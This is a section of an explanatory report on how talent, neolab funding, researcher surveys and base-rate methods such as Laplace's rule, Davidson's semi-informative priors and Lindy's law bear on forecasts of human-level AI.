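Competition between labs can raise a researcher's pay well above the value of what they add to the field. Epoch AI suggests that the labs may be competing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If winning were worth only $10 trillion in total, a recruit who raised a lab's chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million to it. Most of that gain could come at the expense of rival labs. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies base their offers on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person, and that they can afford to because the offers are tiny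 compared with their other spending. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, over 7,000 times a $100 million package. On this account, pay would fall if the companies ran short of cash, even if researchers' abilities stayed the same.

Labs may also pay for proof of talent. In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) asks how far talent is scarce and how far employers have failed to discover it. He notes that people can earn large premiums even when their talent is mediocre. This could easily happen in AI, because researchers can only show that they are good at running huge experiments if they are allowed to run one. A few hundred people have had the chance, and labs compete for them because an untested person could waste months of scarce compute.

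Economists disagree about whether stars must be more talented than other people. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) contrasts Rosen's view, in which stars are more talented, with his own theory that a star can emerge among equally talented artists because fans prefer artists whom other fans already know. A famous AI researcher may similarly attract investors and recruits who expect others to join too.

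If the best-paid researchers have rare talent, their replacements would be weaker if they left. If they are just the ones who have had a chance to prove themselves, their departure would open up opportunities for others, as the deaths of star scientists did in the life sciences. Pay probably reflects some of both, so it gives little reason to expect that losing a hundred leading researchers would cause a longer delay than the natural experiments suggest.

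### Bets on small new groups

Investors also pay for exceptional researchers when they fund neolabs, which are new AI companies that put research before products and are usually started by well-known researchers. These investors are often betting that the next breakthrough will come from a small new group rather than from the thousands of people at the frontier labs.

Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Only slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

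Other estimates of the money raised are larger. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* puts the total at more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years, though Radical Ventures invests in neolabs and has a reason to make the trend look big. *The Virgin Unicorns*, by the computer scientist Etzioni (2026), lists twelve labs that had raised more than $29 billion, at a combined valuation of nearly $130 billion, without selling anything. Those twelve raised more than The Economist's 29, so the totals depend on which companies people count and when.

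| Neolab | Founder's previous position | Reported funding | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | $8 billion | Safe superintelligence as its only product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer | $2 billion | AI that extends human will and judgement |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | $1.2 billion | AI that runs its own research |
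| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector, doctoral student at Stanford | $1.2 billion | Models that need much less data and compute |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, researcher at Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Superintelligence through reinforcement learning |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist | About $1 billion | Models that understand the physical world |

Safe Superintelligence is the purest example of investors betting on one person's judgement. Sutskever has told them very little about what they will get. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* quotes a podcast interview in which he said only that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them. He also said AI was returning to an "age of research" after five years of scaling.

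Investors in Ineffable Intelligence are backing a method as well as a person. Silver, one of the main researchers behind AlphaZero, wants to build superintelligence with the same kind of trial-and-error learning that AlphaZero used. The company raised its money in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that four of the six senior people it later hired came from Google DeepMind, and that three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II.

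So the new groups consist largely of people already famous in the field. Spector, who was 25 when he raised his first $180 million, is the only newcomer in the table. The funding is therefore evidence that the next breakthrough may come from a new institution, but it gives much less support to the idea that it will come from a new generation of researchers. However, investors may just find it easier to judge people with a record, and few of them would have recognised Krizhevsky in 2010.

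Neolabs also have much less compute than the companies their founders left. Anthropic spends $1.1 billion on compute about every ten days. A neolab has enough money to find a new idea that works in small experiments. But it would probably need a larger partner to discover how good an idea is if its advantage appears only at very large scale, as the transformer's mostly did.

### What a valuation implies about probability

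A neolab can have a high valuation even if it is unlikely to succeed. Safe Superintelligence, for example, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. If success would make the company worth $2 trillion and failure would leave it worth nothing, $32 billion is a fair price at a 1.6% chance of success.

But investors also want a return on their money, and later investors will take part of the company. Suppose success would take five years, early investors want 20% a year on average, and new share issues halve their stake. The necessary chance of success is then

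32 × 1.2⁵ / (0.5 × 2,000) ≈ 8%.

The answer depends even more on what success is worth, which nobody knows.

| Company's value if it succeeds | Chance needed, simplest calculation | Chance needed, with returns and dilution |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 6.4% | 32% |
| $2 trillion | 1.6% | 8% |
| $10 trillion | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The same valuation is therefore compatible with a chance of success anywhere from well under 1% to about a third. We also can't infer from it how likely a breakthrough is, because a neolab could discover something important but make little money if frontier labs copied it within months. It could also make money without a breakthrough, by selling useful software or by selling the company.

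Investors are paying partly for the staff. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* describes funding rounds of $100–200 million as a way to secure a team of about fifteen leading researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can make them offers. A $200 million round works out to roughly $13 million per researcher. If the research fails, a larger company may still pay well for the team, so investors can accept a lower chance of a breakthrough than the table suggests. Valuations of private companies also tend to reflect the views of the most optimistic investors, since people who think a neolab is worthless cannot easily bet against it.

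Small chances for each company could still add up. If 29 neolabs each had an independent 3% chance of an important breakthrough, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 59%. If they were all pursuing the same idea and would succeed or fail together, it would be 3%. The neolabs' methods differ considerably, so the chance that at least one succeeds is probably well above the chance for any one of them. But we can't estimate each company's chance from its funding, and the funding should change a forecast of superhuman AI very little.

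### Copying the best researcher in software

How much researchers differ in ability matters to a forecast partly because AI systems may one day do research as well as people. If a company could copy any researcher's abilities in software and run as many copies as it liked, its choice of researcher would matter enormously if the best were a hundred times as productive as the average. Epoch AI points out that a large pay gap doesn't imply the choice would matter this much if the superstar effect explains most of the gap.

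In the example with ten experiments, copies of the very good researcher would get two insights from each round, and copies of the star would get three. If progress is proportional to insights, the star's copies would do three years of the other group's work in two. With a 10% difference in ability, they would save only about three months. With a hundredfold difference, they would finish in 11 days, if the experiments could run that fast.

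The same example implies that huge numbers of AI researchers may achieve less than people expect. A million copies of the very good researcher would still get only two insights if they all thought alike and had compute for only ten experiments. A forecaster who uses the superstar effect to explain high pay should therefore give less weight to how many AI researchers a lab can run, and more to their research taste and the compute they have for experiments.

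Epoch AI doubts that the size of the gap between human researchers matters much to people who expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems build ever better successors. AI need not stop at the level of the best human, and a system that got insights from six experiments out of ten would be twice as fast as the star. A small gap between researchers might even shorten the timeline slightly. If the best researchers are only a little better than average ones, an AI system that has just reached the average will probably soon pass the best.

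## What AI researchers say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews show what people in the field expect more directly than pay and funding do. AI researchers know better than anyone which problems they have tried and failed to solve, but as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, they have no track record of predicting when AI will match people at everything. Their opinions about what research needs therefore deserve more weight than their predicted dates.

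### Whether new ideas are needed

The best-known recent survey on this comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. A panel of 24 experienced researchers reviewed the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and surveyed 475 researchers (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). The panel asked them how likely "scaling up current approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought it unlikely. The panel thought that current systems were poor at long-term planning, could not keep learning after training, and lacked anything like a person's memory of past events.

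Most of the respondents (67%) worked in academia, and 19% worked in companies (AAAI, 2025). They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. People with strong opinions about AGI may therefore have been more likely to answer the question about scaling.

The survey is good evidence that most researchers expected to need something beyond more compute, but its wording also limits what we can infer about timing. A researcher who expected the new idea within two years would have given the same answer as one who expected it in forty. OpenAI released its preview of o1 in September 2024, while the panel was at work. Someone who counted o1's training by reward as a new approach could have called scaling insufficient that summer and seen a missing idea arrive by the autumn.

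Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that opinions depended heavily on where people worked. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Most of the seven at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path of steady improvements to AI that automates AI research. The nine academics were more divided, and more of them expected major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove. But one professor described research as an enormous search through design choices, and saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work.

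Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, whereas AI models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Even people with decades of experience find it hard to recognise the exceptional ideas. If these researchers are right, people will keep choosing research directions for some time after AI takes over the programming, and differences in research taste will matter for longer than differences in technical skill.

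The most famous people in the field also disagree. In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that larger language models alone would never reach human-level AI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-level AI could come as early as 2026. Sutskever's remark about a new "age of research" puts him closer to LeCun. All three have a financial interest in being believed. LeCun and Sutskever have raised billions of dollars for companies that depend on new ideas, and Anthropic needs investors who will pay for ever more chips.

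The disagreement is older than ChatGPT. The writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and thinkers for a book in 2018. According to The Verge (2018), some told him that the field already had most of the basic tools, and others said that it still lacked many fundamental breakthroughs. Those who had built their careers on deep learning mostly expected neural networks to be enough, while those from other parts of AI tended to think their own methods would be necessary, so people seem to judge what is missing partly by what they know how to do.

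Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Ford that the missing breakthroughs had nothing to do with larger datasets or faster machines. But he did not conclude that AGI was far away. He cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about it the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction about 16 hours after Rutherford spoke. A forecaster who is convinced that an idea is missing should therefore widen the range of dates in both directions.

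### Researchers compared with computing power

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has the most direct question about how much the number of researchers matters. The research group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. It asked some of them how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much researcher effort, for example with 500 researchers "of the same quality" instead of 1,000. It asked others similar questions about other inputs.

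| Imagined change | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 60% |

If progress is proportional to some power of each input, respondents' answers imply that halving hardware would have reduced progress by 37%, compared with 25% for halving researchers. The raw answers make hardware appear more than twice as important as researchers because, in the hardware question, a dollar ends up buying a quarter as much computing, not half. A fourfold cut that leaves 40% of the progress is the same as two halvings that each leave 63%, since 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4. The true gap may be somewhat larger than 37% versus 25%, because hardware would have been four times as expensive only at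 the end of the period.

The 25% figure fits the idea that researchers are partly replaceable. It implies that progress is roughly proportional to the number of researchers to the power of 0.4, so doubling their number would speed up progress by about a third, slightly less than under the square-root rule used earlier. If this held in future, halving the number of researchers would lengthen a five-year wait to about six years and eight months. Losing the best half would presumably slow progress more, since the respondents were imagining a loss that left average quality unchanged. They also answered before ChatGPT came out, when a typical project needed much less compute.

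In an older survey, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked more than 400 AI researchers what held back their work. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority if they had more money, and as a limit on which projects they took up. University and company researchers mostly agreed. This seems to be the opposite of the AI Impacts result, but the two don't really conflict. People tend to choose projects that fit the computers they have, and then notice that they are short of skilled colleagues. The field as a whole could still owe most of its progress to better chips.

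People inside the labs worry more about compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would increase research labour 900-fold, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were.

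Most of the five researchers said experiments would take too long to run for progress to speed up more than that. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. The extra labour would help small experiments most, because most of the work in them is writing the code, but some methods only work at large scale. One researcher suspected that learning from human feedback, which greatly improved GPT-3, might have done nothing for GPT-2. The five disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One thought that many people already choose well and that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, and that tireless copies would run more of those.

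If the pace of progress were proportional to research labour to the power of 0.4, as the 2022 survey suggests, a 900-fold increase in labour would make progress about 15 times faster, which is in the upper part of the range the five interviewees gave. The bottom of their range implies that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 7%. So lab researchers put the value of extra labour between the survey's estimate and almost nothing, as we might expect when compute stays fixed and labour grows so much. But the interviews took place in March 2024 with people the interviewers already knew, and Forethought says the answers probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

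None of these questions distinguishes the best researchers from the rest. The AI Futures Project asked twelve people how far the top researchers exceed others in research taste. Their answers suggest that taste increases by roughly 55% with each standard deviation, and that the rate is about the same from the median to the 90th percentile as from there to the very best. In the project's forecasting model, a researcher three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste.

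If output were proportional to taste, it would be spread much more evenly across researchers than under the earlier rules for how output falls with rank. The top 100 of 10,000 researchers would produce only about 3% of the total, instead of 10% or 53%, so their sudden departure would do less initial damage than in even the mildest of those cases. However, leading researchers often set the direction for a whole team, so their taste affects far more experiments than their own. Twelve people's guesses are also very little evidence, though hardly anyone else has tried to measure this.

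### Who will build it

Surveys usually ask when human-level AI will arrive rather than who will build it. The interviews by Field and colleagues come closest to addressing the role of companies. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether labs would release AI that can do AI research, half expected labs to keep it for their own use and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping it in-house was that a release would help competitors. Ten people also mentioned scarce compute, since chips that are serving customers can't run research at the same time.

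If labs do keep such systems to themselves, universities, neolabs and smaller countries will find it harder to contribute, and the last breakthroughs before superhuman AI will come from a few companies. But labs may not be able to keep them secret. They need revenue, and one start-up founder argued that a company that must raise another $20 billion every year can't easily hide its best product. Three interviewees also thought secrets would get out through departing staff, spies or independent discovery by others, as they have before.

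The interviews offer only impressions of how countries differ. A professor from China said that the country's AI companies focused on making money from applications and that people there found an intelligence explosion implausible. Field and colleagues call their evidence on this speculative. A company also doesn't need to believe in an intelligence explosion to make breakthroughs. DeepSeek published R1 within months of o1, regardless of what most people in China thought about superhuman AI.

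Forecasters have said more about whether newcomers will be hired. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from late 2025, the median expert expected people with at most a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies until 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023.

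These figures cover all jobs, not just AI research, and a lab could still hire a brilliant graduate. But if big companies hire few beginners, fewer people will get the experience and compute they need to contribute at the frontier, and today's researchers will do a larger share of the work. The field could still grow by recruiting experienced physicists and programmers. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032. Experts seem to expect very small groups to achieve a lot with AI, though not necessarily in AI research.

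### The dates researchers give

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May 2026. Only the bottom row of the table is recent. The other rows show historical figures, the first of which comes from Muehlhauser's (2016) study of old AI forecasts.

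| Year asked | Who answered | What they predicted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Adult human-level intelligence | 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, 42% later |
| 2018 | 18 of Ford's interviewees | 50% chance of AGI | 2099 on average |
| 2022 | 738 conference researchers | 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
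| 2023 | 2,778 conference researchers | The same | 2047 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AGI that outdoes strong professionals at almost all non-physical work | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |

The experts' 2050 date, from 2026, applies only if AGI arrives this century, and they gave a 20% chance that it won't. Allowing for that, their forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a date of 2047 if it does arrive by then. The panel was asked whether most of its members would agree that AGI existed, which could happen some time after AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report because of an error over a question that likewise asked people to predict other people's judgements, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

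Small changes in wording can move the dates by decades. In 2023 some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents who were asked to name a year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. These differences are so large that we can learn little from the exact median. The change over time is more informative, because Grace and colleagues used the same wording each time, and the date for every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

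### Age, region and employer

AI's founders are the standard example of biased forecasters. Many of them attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off explosive growth in science in 1978.

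Muehlhauser read such predictions in their original context and found that later writers had exaggerated the optimism of some of them. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving machinery. Minsky denied making the most famous prediction, quoted in a magazine in 1970, that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Less famous scientists were more cautious in the 1972 survey, where 42% correctly expected to wait more than fifty years.

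The founders' main mistake may have been misjudging which problems were hard. Some believed that a program able to play great chess would contain the essence of human thought. Modern researchers have made similar mistakes. The respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Three years after that survey, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. If researchers are this unsure which abilities will come first, they are probably just as unsure which ones still need a breakthrough.

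Over a third of the past predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever people made them. Good, for example, guessed about 20 years in 1959, 16 years in 1962 and 24 years in 1970. Armstrong and Sotala also compared each predicted date with how long the forecaster could expect to live, to test a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The dates did not cluster near the end of forecasters' lives. Perhaps people say about twenty years when they think something is possible but can't see how to do it. The median answers of 2023 and 2026 both imply waits of 24 years, so present forecasters may have the same habit.

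In the 2023 survey, neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the dates people gave. Each comparison included only about 200 people, so it might have missed a modest effect, though probably not one large enough to change a forecast much. Ford thought that younger researchers were more optimistic, since several of his interviewees were in their seventies and had lived through the field's disappointments. But the only two people who let him publish their dates don't fit this pattern. Ray Kurzweil, who was 70, said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was 63, said 2200.

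Region has a clearer effect. In the 2023 survey, people who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. They also gave earlier dates than North Americans in 2016 and 2022. Nobody has explained why. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the scepticism about an intelligence explosion that interviewees reported from China, because someone can expect human-level AI soon without expecting it to improve itself rapidly. Region also affects the overall result less than question wording does. About 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region was known had studied in Asia. If the share had been 20%, the average date would have been only about two years later.

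Researchers' forecasts seem to depend most on where they work. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), leaders of frontier companies predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than the expert panel. Staff at the labs told Field and colleagues that they had watched critics' arguments fail year after year. Other interviewees said that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and that labs gain from exaggerating what they can do. University researchers have the opposite bias because they earn respect by criticising. One interviewee said that anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". AAAI traces some of this caution to earlier periods when the field promised too much and lost support.

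Colleagues tended to agree, so a hundred answers from one lab provide much less information than a hundred independent opinions. The 2023 survey also underrepresented people in industry, whose share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

We can't judge which side is right from their motives, but we may be able to from their past predictions. Experts have recently underestimated how quickly AI would gain specific abilities. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that meant only five problems out of 15. In spring 2026, the experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time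 at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey had finished. The most sceptical quarter of the panel had given AI a 30% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040.

These errors are a reason to expect particular abilities sooner than the typical expert does, but they are weaker evidence that superhuman AI will arrive sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when superhuman AI will arrive, if one of them thinks AI will do well on tests long before it can do a researcher's job.

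## Estimating how many breakthroughs are missing and how long they will take

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and 70 years later they still haven't succeeded. Forecasters who don't trust experts' dates can use several methods to turn a record like this into a probability. These methods require almost no knowledge of how AI works, but their results depend heavily on what the forecaster decides to count.

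### Seventy years of failure

The oldest method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His "rule of succession" adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. After 70 years without human-level AI, that share is one in 72, or a 1.4% chance of success next year and about 12% over ten years.

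Laplace's rule overestimates the probability of things that have never happened. In 1956 it would have given researchers a 50% chance of building human-level AI within one year and 91% within ten. Davidson's essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the example of the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003. After it had stood for 19 years, the rule implied a one-in-21 chance that it would collapse in the next year.

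Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's general approach but replaces the 50% with a more sensible starting point. He asks when researchers will build AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Let p be the chance of success in the first year of trying. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

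1 / (1/p + n).

Davidson's central value for p is 1/300. This is like starting with an imaginary record of one success in 300 attempts. Seventy real failures turn it into one success in 370, so the chance for next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. It falls slightly with each further failure, and the chance of ten more failures in a row is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379 ≈ 97.4%.

That leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years. On these assumptions, the chance would take another 369 years to reach 50%.

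Davidson chose 1/300 by looking at comparable projects. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, in a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously estimates a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a p of 1/300. He also derives a value of about 1/170 from famous mathematical conjectures, and one below 1/130 from the rarity of technologies that transform work and society. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

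This choice matters much more than the 70 years of failure, which lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. In Davidson's model, then, the failures don't show that AGI must be far away, though people sometimes argue that they do. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next decade must have other evidence or think that the project always needed centuries.

Davidson's formula treats AI research as a series of trials, although researchers don't really make separate yearly attempts to build AGI. The trials don't need to be real, because the formula is a way of spreading probability over the total effort that AGI might require, and anyone who makes a forecast has to do that somehow. This answers a critic who objected, in a comment on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report, that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", so the probability of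 that trial succeeding is meaningless.

### Researchers and computing power as trials

A year of AI research now involves far more work than a year in the 1960s, so Davidson also counted effort directly. He defined a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years the field has ever put in, rather than as a single researcher-year. If the field grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

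American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, which counts as roughly four trials a year. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by 11% a year, or roughly ten trials. Counting trials by research growth raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare these trials with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The field's total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period. Since 44-fold is about five and a half doublings, he assumed that doubling the research was worth about five doublings of compute. He also considered how much computing brains and evolution had needed to produce human intelligence.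 Compute was growing so fast that these methods together gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

The table shows Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

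The last column excludes failures before 2000, around when computers comparable to the brain first became affordable. If AGI was impossible on earlier machines, we learn little from the failure to build it on them.

Davidson gave the three methods equal weight, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These figures are now out of date. He calculated that the 2036 estimate would drop to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. But one of his two spending forecasts assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, which is almost certainly far too low given that Anthropic alone spends almost $40 billion a year on compute. The coming decade will therefore probably contain many more trials than he expected.

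A bigger problem is that the method leaves out so much evidence. It uses only the fact that AGI does not exist yet, so its estimates would be the same whether the best AI systems could barely add or could prove famous conjectures. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was still so far from human abilities. Today it probably makes them too low. The method also can't predict who will succeed, or whether anyone else will expect it.

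### The time since the last paradigm

Scott Alexander's argument on Astral Codex Ten, from May 2026, starts the clock much later. He asks when somebody will find a paradigm as important as the transformer and the language models built on it, which arrived nine years ago. His answer uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about another T. The chance that the next paradigm arrives within t years is then

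t / (T + t).

For T = 9, that is 3/12, or 25%, within three years, and 9/18, or 50%, within nine.

If we are at a random point in the gap between two paradigms, there is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of it. The nine years since the last paradigm would then make up at least three-quarters of the gap, leaving at most three years to go. The same reasoning gives a 10% chance that the wait will last more than 81 years.

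Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach this formula by fixing a different fault in Laplace's rule, its dependence on the unit of time. Suppose a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if a decade counts as one trial, but 52% if each year does. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which Lindy's law also gives. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula overestimates the chance of an event if there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed.

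Davidson's formula is the same as Alexander's, but with T set to 369 years instead of nine. Over the next ten years, Alexander's version gives a 53% chance of a new paradigm, while Davidson's gives a 2.6% chance of AGI. These figures differ mostly because Alexander and Davidson are predicting different events, and a new paradigm might not lead to AGI. Alexander only wanted to show that even someone who thinks language models are a dead end has no good reason to be confident that AGI is decades away.

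### Counting researchers instead of years

Alexander's formula gives 2018 the same weight as 2026, although many more people now work on AI. We can correct for this by replacing years with researcher-years. The chance of a new paradigm then reaches 50% once researchers have done as much additional work as they did between 2017 and today.

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 20% a year, so that the continuous growth rate k is the natural logarithm of 1.2, or 0.18. Measured in years of work by today's workforce, the effort since the transformer is

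(1 − e^(−9k)) / k ≈ 4.4,

and the effort over the next t years will be

(e^(kt) − 1) / k.

The two are equal when t is about 3.2, so the median wait falls from nine years to just over three. Growth shortens the longest waits even more.

| Growth in researchers per year | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 9.0 years | 81 years |
| 9% | 1.9 years | 5.0 years | 21 years |
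| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 12 years |
| 40% | 0.8 years | 2.0 years | 7 years |

A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applied a similar argument to people interested in when AI will arrive, rather than to researchers. If their number grows exponentially, most of them live shortly before AGI arrives, so a typical member of the group should expect AGI after about one more doubling. At 20% annual growth, a doubling takes 3.8 years.

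The weak point of the researcher-year version is its assumption that a researcher-year in 2029 has the same chance of producing the new paradigm as one in 2018. If ideas become harder to find as a field matures, later researcher-years are less likely to produce it. Under Davidson's assumption, in which every 1% rise in total effort counts the same, steady growth produces the same number of trials every year. The median wait then goes back to nine years, and extra researchers shorten it only if the field starts growing faster than before.

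The truth is probably between these two cases. If one new paradigm is missing, a median wait of about five years seems reasonable, with an 80% range from eight months to 20 years. The researcher-year formula gives these figures at 9% growth, roughly the long-run growth rate of AI publications. The wait would be shorter if AI systems did a large share of the research, since their work should count as effort too.

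We also don't know how much of the past effort was a search for a new paradigm. Alexander points out that labs have little reason to risk money on one while larger language models keep getting better. Most researchers since 2017 have been improving the existing paradigm, so nine years without a replacement are weaker evidence that one is hard to find than they seem. Similarly, hiring ten thousand more people to improve language models may hardly speed up the search. Several of the neolabs are looking for alternatives, so their billions could matter more than their small staffs suggest.

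### Which breakthroughs to count

The answer also depends on which past breakthrough we use as the benchmark. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, though not language models. Someone who agrees would count from the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered "Probably so." If the missing change is as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years.

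Using only the latest breakthrough also throws away information about the earlier ones. Sevilla and Erdil have a version of the formula for several past events. If there have been S breakthroughs in T years, counting from the first of them, the chance that none will arrive in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S).

Applied to different selections from Alexander's own list, the formula gives very different answers.

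| Breakthroughs counted | Years since the first | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3.0 years | 9.0 years |
| Deep learning, transformer | 16 | 2.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967), deep learning, transformer | 59 | 5.9 years | 15 years |
| Deep learning, transformer, learning from human feedback, reasoning models | 16 | 1.2 years | 3.0 years |

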